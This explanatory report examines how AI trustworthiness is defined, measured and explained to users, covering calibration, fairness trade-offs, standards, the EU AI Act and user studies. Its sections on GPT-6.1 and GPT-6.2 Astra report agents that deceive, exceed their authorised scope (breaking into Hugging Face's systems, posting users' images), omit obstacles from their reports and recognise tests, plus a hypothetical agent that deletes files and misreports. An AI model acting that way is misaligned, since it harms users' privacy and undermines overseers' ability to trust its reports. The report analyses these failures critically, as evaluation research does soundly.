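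A new user has no habits to break and wants the more accurate version. A maker with both new and existing users might still release it, if it explains the change to existing users in terms they can act on. If it only announces "improved accuracy", they won't know that fingernail moles, for example, now need a doctor's opinion.

In AI agents, parts other than the network can change too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about a system holds only for the exact configuration that produced it. A new prompt, tool or collection of documents can invalidate that evidence, so they want makers to record every such change and retest whatever it affects. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure in its files, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part has obviously failed.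 The technician could not have foreseen the problem from past experience with the assistant, because the files were up to date then.

### Showing users several answers

Many systems give different answers on different runs, so their makers could show users more than one answer. Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 252 participants, who read one, two or three passages that a language model had written in reply to the same question. In some sets, the passages contradicted each other. Participants who saw contradictions thought less of the AI's abilities and understood the information better. The benefit was smaller with three passages than with two, perhaps because comparing three takes more effort than most people will put in.

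The participants were probably right to think less of the AI, since the contradictions were evidence of error. However, a reader who notices a contradiction, such as two different dates for a treaty, may still have no way to tell which passage is right.

Contradictions within a single answer can also help users. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the explanations that accompanied a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and users can check the sources themselves.

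A second answer helps users spot mistakes when a network's errors vary between runs. Suppose Agent A answers each yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the user sees two independent runs. The two answers will differ 18% of the time, so the user knows to check. When they agree, they are right nearly 99% of the time. Agent B always gives the same answer twice and is wrong on half of the questions, so it scores higher on consistency than Agent A even though a second run exposes none of its mistakes.

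Cicek's figures suggest that a real chatbot can be closer to the harder case. On the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini didn't get right all ten times, two of its answers would have agreed on the wrong verdict more than half the time. Asking a second agent running on the same model may not help either, because such agents tended to fail together in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite.

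## Why trustworthiness is hard to define for a deployed network

Accuracy, calibration and consistency describe a network's answers to questions testers chose. When a company builds the network into a product, users also depend on what the company does. The mole app's maker stores users' photographs, replaces the network when it likes and decides whether to answer complaints. Standards bodies and governments have therefore written broader definitions of trustworthiness, but these are hard to turn into measurements.

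### Three official definitions

*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), gives the shortest definition, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The joint committee responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reports that a group collected contributions and based the definition on what they had in common, which may be why the wording fits almost any product.

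Because the definition refers to expectations, trustworthiness depends on people as well as on the product. Suppose a mole app catches five melanomas in six. A dermatologist who uses it to decide which patients to see first may expect no more than that, while a man who has read "never miss a melanoma" in an advertisement expects much more. By this definition, the maker could make the app more trustworthy by toning down the advertisement. This makes some sense, because people can depend more safely on a product whose limits they know. But a maker could also meet the definition by persuading everyone to expect very little.

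The word "verifiable" means the definition also requires objective evidence. An app that recognised every melanoma would not qualify as trustworthy if nobody had tested it. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to verify the app, and a casual user with five moles has too few cases to do so.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a list instead. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

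- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

In 2019 a group of 52 experts published guidelines on trustworthy AI for the European Union. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was one of the experts, lists the guidelines' seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

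The three lists overlap but don't match. ISO/IEC give 15 characteristics as examples, and neither fairness nor explainability is among them, perhaps because the document covers information technology in general. Only the EU group includes effects on society and the environment. All three lists include robustness as one item among many, and NIST means more by it than invariance. NIST wants a system to keep working in a broad range of circumstances, including unanticipated uses, and to limit harm to people in unexpected settings.

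### Network, product and organization

NIST describes all its trustworthiness characteristics as belonging to people and machines together, so assigning each one to the network, the product or the organization is only approximate. The assignments in the table are this report's judgement and don't appear in any of the three documents, but they help show which characteristics a test of the network could establish.

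| Attribute | Mainly a property of | Agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the network, for a stated population | yes, where testers know the right answers |
| Robustness | the network | yes, for a stated set of perturbations |
| Explainability | the network and the screens around it | no |
| Fairness | the network and the way people use it | several, which can conflict |
| Security | the product | only for known attacks |
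| Safety | the product in a particular use | no general one |
| Human oversight | the product and the organization | no |
| Privacy | all three | only for what a network reveals about its training data |
| Transparency | the organization | no |
| Accountability | the organization | no |
| Effects on society and the environment | the organization and its customers | for energy use, not for effects on society |

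Engineers can measure accuracy and robustness using only the network and a set of test inputs. This makes the results easy to publish, but it doesn't make these two properties more important to users than other aspects of trustworthiness.

Fairness can be measured in several ways, and each captures only part of what people mean by the word. One measure compares how often a system catches the condition in different groups. If the mole app flags 90 of 100 melanomas on light skin and 60 of 100 on dark skin, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap would fall to zero whether the maker improved the app for dark skin until it caught 90 or worsened it for light skin until it caught only 60. NIST also notes that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A blind user, for example, may be unable to take a usable photograph of a mole.

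One part of privacy has an exact definition. A training method is differentially private, with a privacy parameter ε, if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's photograph was in the training data. With ε = 1, studying the finished network can raise that probability to at most 73%, because the odds can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. A smaller ε gives more protection but usually lowers accuracy, because the method has to add more random noise during training.

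This guarantee limits only what someone could learn from the finished network. It would not stop the maker from selling the photographs or an agent from sending them elsewhere. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites. Those users lost their privacy, no matter how little anyone could learn about the training data from the network's weights.

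In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, accountability means being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. Suppose the app labels a woman's mole "harmless" in March and a doctor diagnoses melanoma in September. To hold anybody accountable, she needs a record of which version of the app gave the answer, an organization that has to respond, and a remedy if that organization was at fault. If the app's maker rents the network from another company, each may blame the other, and no test of the network would settle who is accountable.

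NIST uses "transparency" to mean the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs. A maker could be transparent about an app's most important weakness by stating on the first screen that it misses one melanoma in six, but this wouldn't make the app more accurate. NIST notes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

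### The case against one score for every use

It would be convenient to combine all these attributes in a single number. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) surveys ways of achieving many of the attributes but declares levels of trustworthiness to be outside its scope. There is a good argument that no single number could hold for every user and every use. It has four premises:

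1. Trust is in someone for something.
2. People use a general-purpose network for tasks that nobody listed in advance.
3. The attributes can conflict, so improving one can make another worse.
4. The attributes have no common unit.

If these claims are true, a score can guide a user's decision only if it comes with a stated task, group of users and way of weighing one attribute against another.

People might trust a sister to look after their children but not to fill in their tax return. Jacovi and colleagues apply the same idea to machines by tying a network's trustworthiness to a particular commitment, which they call a contract. People also call somebody trustworthy without naming a task, and a reputation for honesty does carry over between tasks because the person's motives do. Banks can use one credit score for many kinds of loan because it predicts essentially one thing, whether the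 borrower will repay. A network's successes carry over much less predictably, as Vafa and colleagues' work on human generalization suggests, so a network's general reputation is weaker evidence about its next task.

An app that checks moles has one task, and its maker can test it on that task. People ask a chatbot about contracts, rashes, recipes and homework, and no one has specified an intended use to validate it for. Its maker can take a random sample of real requests and measure how often the answers are right, but a high average doesn't mean the chatbot is reliable for an unusual, serious request. If one request in 1,000 concerns the dose of a medicine and the model gets half of those wrong, these errors lower its average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

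The best-documented conflict between attributes is between calibration and equal error rates across groups, and it comes from US courts rather than neural networks. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of the white defendants. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in the same year that the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Of the defendants with a score of 7, 61% of the Black and 60% of the white defendants reoffended.

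Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The mole app shows why:

| | Group with many melanomas | Group with few melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas | 100 | 20 |
| Melanomas flagged | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 50% |
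| Share of healthy people alarmed | 10% | 1.8% |

The app catches 90% of the melanomas in both groups, and an alarm is equally likely to be correct in both. But healthy people in the group with many melanomas are more than five times as likely to get a false alarm. The maker could equalize the false alarm rates only by catching a different share of melanomas in each group or by letting alarms be more reliable in one group than in the other. More data wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made the app perfect. A further complication in the COMPAS case is that records of reoffending partly reflect whom the police arrest.

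Some conflicts between attributes are not mathematically unavoidable. Robust image networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones, but better training may narrow that gap. Developers sometimes improve two competing attributes at once. OpenAI claims that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, a user comparing the two models on these attributes has no trade-off to make. But according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also found that the model was more likely to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope, while its written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

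Different aspects of trustworthiness can be combined into a single score, but somebody has to choose the weights. Health economists already combine length and quality of life in one figure, and consumer magazines rate washing machines on price, noise and water use together. One mole app could score 90 for accuracy and 40 for privacy, and another 75 and 80. If accuracy gets four fifths of the weight, the first app wins by 80 to 76. With equal weights, the second wins by 77.5 to 65. NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests comparing the lowest scores, and by that measure the second app wins by 75 to 40. A person with a suspicious mole and a politician who fears a leak have good reasons to choose different weights.

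This is the weakest of the four premises as stated, but the argument can do without it. The argument requires only that sensible users weigh the attributes differently. It is also compatible with scores that have a narrower purpose, such as the share of melanomas that an app misses in home photographs of dark skin, and with public grades labeled with their intended users and uses.

### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

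Some philosophers object to the term "trustworthy AI" itself. In 2020 Mark Ryan argued that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He considered three accounts of trust. The affective account requires a trusted person to act out of goodwill towards the one who trusts, and the normative account requires that the trusted person can be held responsible for a betrayal. AI fails both because it has no goodwill and can't bear responsibility. It does fit the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction that someone will perform, but Ryan holds that this is only reliance. He also warned that calling AI trustworthy can draw attention away from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

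Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues replied in 2024 that trustworthiness in a machine can differ from trustworthiness in a person. They propose defining it as reliability combined with morally important features, such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. Part of this dispute is only about the word "trustworthy". Ryan's warning is more important, because privacy and accountability depend largely on the organization, which users may overlook if they ask only about "the AI".

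Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, which doesn't require goodwill. In their view, a machine's obligations come from its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that fails to pump isn't working as it should, although nobody blames it. Similarly, an app whose function is to tell melanomas from harmless moles is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to do so. In ordinary talk, people call the app trustworthy when it comes close enough to full trustworthiness for the purpose at hand.

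This account explains why invariance is not enough. A mole app that gives stable but wrong answers fails its obligation, because its function isn't to give stable answers. The account is harder to apply when a function is vague or bad for the user. A general chatbot's function might be to help with anything, to keep people talking or to sell subscriptions, and each function creates different obligations. An app designed mainly to sell dermatologist appointments could meet the obligations its designer set and still not deserve its users' trust.

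In 2024 John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argued that machines can't be morally trustworthy, that encouraging moral trust in them is wrong, and that people don't need such trust anyway. In their view, a machine should communicate how reliable it is so that people can decide how far to rely on it. They compared this to people's ability to judge the quality of their own information before acting on it.

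This answer is attractive for a single diagnosis because it turns the problem into one of calibration and discrimination, which testers can measure, and doesn't ask users to judge a machine's motives. But a user who uploads a photograph is also exposed to what the company does with it, and the proposal covers this only if the company reports reliably on itself too. The proposal also requires the machine to report accurately on itself, which becomes a problem when the machine is an agent that reports on its own work.

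### What changes after release

A test measures a network at one time, under one set of conditions. After release, the inputs change as new people start using the network with different phones and different questions. Corruption tests miss this change, which is called distribution shift. Updates also change the network itself, and can introduce errors where users have learned to expect none.

Casual users may not hear about an update even when the model's maker announces it, because many people use a model through another company's app. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to such companies when it released a new version of Astra in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra tended towards detailed, formatted answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra is briefer and more direct by default. OpenAI suggested that developers moving to the new version revisit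 instructions such as "be concise". If a health app's developer leaves that instruction in place, the new model might shorten its answers so much that it drops a caveat. The app would look the same, and its users would have received no notice of the change.

Trustworthiness is harder to define when a network can use tools. A person can still ignore a classifier's wrong label, but an agent with access to a browser, files or an email account may have acted before anybody reads its output. Its user needs to know whether the final answer is correct, whether the agent did anything that nobody had authorized, and whether its report of what it did is true.

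### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model because of those last two concerns. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Because these were OpenAI's own tests, outsiders depend on the company's account of how large the problem was.

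Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways, handling complex tasks better and showing less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. An agent that never asks permission will finish more tasks, some of them by means its user would have forbidden. Requiring permission for every step would make this rare, but the agent would then save its user little or no work.

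Input invariance does not address this failure. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent uploads private photographs to an outside website, deletes the originals and reports that it has "tidied some old files". If it does the same for every rewording of the request, it is perfectly invariant and its prompt robustness is 1. Its outcome consistency is also 1, because it frees the space every time. If the benchmark checks only the free space, the agent's accuracy is 100%, and if it states 100% confidence that it will free the space, it is also calibrated.

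To catch the failure, testers need a record of every action the agent took. They can compare the record with what the user allowed and, separately, with what the agent reported. Rabanser and colleagues' metric for compliance with rules makes the first comparison for a fixed set of rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model released in early September, also separates these questions from robustness. It covers robustness to manipulation in one chapter, and tests of obeying restrictions and avoiding deception in another, on alignment.

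OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. The company based it on a July 2026 incident in which its agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

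That is a large improvement on one kind of task, but a score of 0% does not mean that the model never oversteps. Zero failures in 100 independent cases, for example, could still occur with a true failure rate of 3%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Less than three weeks later, news came that GPT-6.1, the next version, had got worse at staying in scope, so a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for the next, even one released a few weeks later.

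OpenAI kept the base model for later versions. According to Engadget, it planned to look for the cause of the problems and use further training that rewards the right behaviour. On 17 November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

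GPT-6.2 doesn't fully settle the concerns about honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "Blocker Deception". The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary, in which OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For instance, an agent might fail to open one of five files and deliver a summary without mentioning it, and the user would have no reason to check. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved.

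The same summary reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi infers that future versions of Astra will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a comparison of two versions. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the finding weakens an assumption behind every measure so far, that a network treats a test input as it would treat the same input from a user. A mole classifier can't treat them differently if the photographs are alike, but an agent could if it can infer from its surroundings that it is in a test.

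Some of what makes a deployed network trustworthy comes from the product built around it. Search Engine Journal describes guidance that includes sample instructions for GPT-6.2 to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Two developers could sell agents that contain the same network, but if only one uses these instructions, the agents could differ in how safely people can depend on them.

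### What the EU AI Act requires, and for whom

The European Union wrote part of its idea of trustworthy AI into law with the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and AI in some products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices that need outside certification.

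Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protect them against attacks such as manipulated inputs and tampered training data. The article sets no numerical threshold. It has the European Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires providers to state their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

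Article 13 specifies what else those instructions must contain. Among other things, the provider has to state:

- the intended purpose of the system
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect them
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
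- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight.

A maker who filled in this list honestly would answer several of the questions that a mole-app user might ask. Requiring the maker to state an intended purpose also fits the argument against a context-free score, because it ties the figures to a use. But the list doesn't mention calibration by name, so a maker could declare 90% accuracy without showing whether answers shown with 83% confidence are right 83% of the time.

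These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products covered by other safety laws. A mole app that needs outside certification as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

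Article 13 also directs the information to "deployers" rather than casual users, requiring instructions that are clear and comprehensible to them. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A clinic that checks its patients' moles with the app is therefore a deployer, but a woman who checks her own mole at home is not. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the assessment list in the EU's earlier guidelines was also primarily for developers and deployers.

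Separate EU rules on medical devices require makers to write instructions that the intended user can readily understand, so the woman with the mole app has some protection. If she shows the same photograph to a general chatbot, she usually has neither set of instructions, because the chatbot's maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis. The AI Act requires the maker to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but knowing this doesn't help her judge how often the chatbot's answers about moles are right.

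## Why these measures are hard to explain to casual users

Suppose the maker of the mole app gave home users all the information that the EU AI Act requires for clinics. A woman checking a mole would have figures for the app's accuracy and robustness and a list of its known weaknesses, but experiments with laypeople suggest that she would still struggle to use this information. She might not know what the percentages refer to or how they apply to her mole, and a fluent explanation could sway her more than the figures do.

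### Ninety-five percent of what?

A percentage is a share of some set of cases, which statisticians call its reference class. Everyday forecasts often don't state this class. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Respondents could choose between rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third option, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

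About two thirds of the respondents in New York chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. Several people said, in their own words, that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Anyone who thinks the 30% refers to time or region has mistaken an uncertain forecast for a certain one, because they assume it will rain for part of the day or in part of the region.

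People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger part of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the meteorologists' meaning, with a correlation of 0.2. Some Italian websites explained the term and warned against these misreadings, but most respondents in Milan still got it wrong.

A misreading doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average was 56% among people who thought the percentage referred to days, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region, so the misunderstanding would rarely have changed whether someone took an umbrella.

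Misunderstanding what a percentage refers to can matter in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have a problem, and when he began to put it that way, his patients seemed less anxious.

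"95% accurate" is at least as ambiguous as the rain forecast. Suppose 2,000 people each check one mole with the app, and 20 of the moles are melanomas. The app flags 19 of the melanomas and 99 harmless moles, and clears the rest.

| What a user might take "95% accurate" to mean | True figure |
|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 95% |
| Share of melanomas that the app flags | 95% |
| Share of harmless moles that the app clears | 95% |
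| Share of alarms that are melanomas | 16% |
| Share of "harmless" results that are right | 99.9% |

A user who receives an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are melanomas. If she takes 95% to be her chance of having cancer, she overestimates it nearly sixfold. A user who is told "harmless" and thinks she still has a 5% chance of cancer overestimates it almost a hundredfold.

The maker can't solve this by printing the 16% instead, because the share of alarms that are right depends on who uses the app. In a specialist clinic where one mole in five is a melanoma, the same app's alarms would be right 83% of the time. To tell users what an alarm means, the maker has to know how common melanoma is among them and say which group the figure describes.

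### Overall accuracy and the answer on the screen

Even a user who understands the reference class has to decide about one mole using an average over many. She may have two averages to go on, the stated accuracy that the maker publishes and the observed accuracy, which is how often the network has been right in cases she has seen.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy influence people's trust in it. In the first experiment, 1,994 US workers from an online marketplace predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and the rest had read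 no figure. Everybody saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, participants learned how often they had been right and that the model had been right in 80% of those cases.

Before this feedback, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched from their own guess to the model's more often than the others did. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback and 1.4% after it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, stated accuracy had no detectable effect once participants had learned that the model was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases. In a third, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated accuracies (50% and 90%), both stated and observed accuracy influenced people after feedback.

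Learning from experience is sensible, but 20 cases is a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time would get 12 to 19 of them right in about 98% of such trials, so a user could observe an accuracy anywhere from 60% to 95%. The stated figures in this experiment came from tests on 500 cases. Observed accuracy does have the advantage of coming from the user's own cases, which may differ from the maker's.

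Neither average shows how likely the answer on the screen is to be right. The network's confidence is supposed to show that, and *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added it to the speed-dating task. Each of the 1,224 participants saw a model whose confidence was always between 0.5 and 0.8 or always between 0.8 and 1. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and after 20 cases participants learned that it had been right in 55% or 95% of them. The table shows how much the higher level of each figure changed people's responses in the next 20 cases, measured in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

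| Higher level of | Belief that the prediction is right | Switching to the prediction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, possibly chance |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Participants who saw higher confidence from the model thought its predictions more likely to be right, but they weren't reliably more willing to follow them. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suggest that the model's confidence may have affected belief simply because participants used the number on the screen as a starting point for their own estimates, which were also on a scale from 0 to 1.

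Each participant saw either a high-confidence model or a low-confidence one, so the experiment couldn't show whether one person would treat a 95% answer differently from a 55% answer. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that people did trust a model more in cases where its confidence was higher, but their decisions with the model's help didn't improve. For decisions to improve, people need information that the model lacks, so that they can correct it when its confidence is low.

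In these results, observed accuracy had by far the most influence on what people did, but a home user of the mole app almost never gets to observe its accuracy. She has to rely on the stated accuracy and the confidence, which influenced people much less.

### How people weigh a 90% chance

A user may understand a probability perfectly well and still not act in proportion to it. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This would help explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance against an unlikely loss. The usual formula for the weight w of a probability p is

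w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The weight equals the probability when the parameter γ (gamma) is 1, and smaller values of γ distort it more. One international survey put γ at 0.71 for Americans. For a probability of 90%, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195. Their sum, 1.123, raised to the power of 1/0.71 is 1.177. The weight is 0.928 ÷ 1.177, or about 0.79, so a 90% chance feels like 79%. By the same formula, a 10% chance feels like 17%.

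Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrated probabilities change what people do, and whether it helps to correct them for this distortion. The correction runs the formula backwards, so that the displayed number should feel like the true probability. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. They then showed different groups one of five versions of the predictions:

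- the network's original probabilities
- calibrated probabilities
- calibrated probabilities with the correction for weighting
- original probabilities with the correction
- calibrated and corrected probabilities, followed by outcomes that the researchers had picked at random.

In the rain task, 150 US online workers, 30 for each version, imagined planning an outdoor activity on each of 20 days. They saw the predicted chance of rain, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 workers, 35 for each version, played bank officers. They read about a borrower, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They could gain or lose up to ten cents on each decision, depending on how good it was. In both tasks, participants also rated their trust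 in the model from 1 to 7 after every case.

Nizri and colleagues measured how closely each person's decisions correlated with the predictions. Calibration alone made almost no difference. Compared with the original probabilities, it produced a marginally higher correlation in the rain task and a slightly lower one in the loan task. Calibrated probabilities with the correction produced the highest correlation in both tasks, and the advantage was statistically significant against every other version except the corrected original probabilities in the loan task. Stated trust varied little between versions. Participants gave the lowest trust ratings to the version with random outcomes, and their ratings of the other four didn't differ significantly.

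People changed their behavior without reporting any change in trust, so a developer who only asked users whether they trusted the app would have missed the effect of the correction.

A closer link between decisions and predictions isn't necessarily an improvement, though. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 40% is sensible, but their decisions correlate less closely with the forecast than those of someone who grows gradually more reluctant as the chance rises. Nizri and colleagues don't compare how often the decisions in each group turned out well. The correction also spreads out the displayed numbers, and other ways of spreading them might have worked equally well. The version with random outcomes suggests only that extreme numbers lose their influence when outcomes don't match them.

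The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, that nobody faced real consequences, and that they took γ from a general survey, although its value varies between people and situations. People who learn probabilities from repeated experience rather than from a description often give rare events too little weight instead of too much, so for them the correction would go in the wrong direction.

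For the mole app, a more serious problem is that the correction can make errors look much less likely than they are. The exact inverse of the formula turns a true 90% into a displayed 97%. The approximate inverse that Nizri and colleagues give turns it into 99.8%, so a one-in-ten chance of error appears as roughly one in 500. A careful user who has worked out that she should accept "harmless" only above 98% would accept this result, although its true confidence is far below her threshold. The correction might help people who go by feeling, but it misleads those who do the arithmetic, and the app can't distinguish between them. In 2022 Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues found that an AI adviser that overstated its confidence could lead people to more accurate final decisions, but that result depends on the adviser being right often enough to make up for the errors that people accept.

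### Warning users that a network is fragile

Fragility is harder to explain than accuracy because it concerns photographs that the user didn't take. A certified radius is exact, but most people don't know what it means. The obvious alternative is a plain warning that a slightly different photograph of the same mole could get a different result.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). Each participant looked at 15 predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score that showed how closely the photograph resembled the training data, and a saliency map. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.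 The 10% who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus. Before starting, each participant read one of five descriptions of the system.

| Introduction | Example predictions | Warning about small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal information | none | no |
| Positive examples | two confident ones | no |
| Negative examples | two unconfident ones | no |
| Full disclosure | one confident, one unconfident | no |
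| Limitations | one confident, one unconfident | yes |

The warning explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion stayed the same. Participants who read it understood this better than those who didn't, scoring 3.99 against 3.40 on a five-point check.

The group with the warning trusted the individual predictions 6.3 points more than the group with minimal information, a statistically significant difference. But the group with the warning had also seen examples and read what they implied. The full-disclosure group differed from it only in not getting the warning, so comparing these two groups isolates the warning's effect. The difference between them was about 2 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 42% of the time if the warning had no effect (p = .421). With about 84 people in each group,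 the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction.

Ventura and colleagues also measured the distance between people's ratings and six indicators of performance, such as the accuracy of the predictions they had seen and the share of melanomas the network caught. They conclude that disclosing limitations affected this distance for ratings of individual cases. The evidence again comes mainly from the comparison with minimal information, where the difference was significant for three of the six indicators for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The experiment therefore supports giving users more than minimal information, but doesn't show that a warning about fragility adds anything to good examples.

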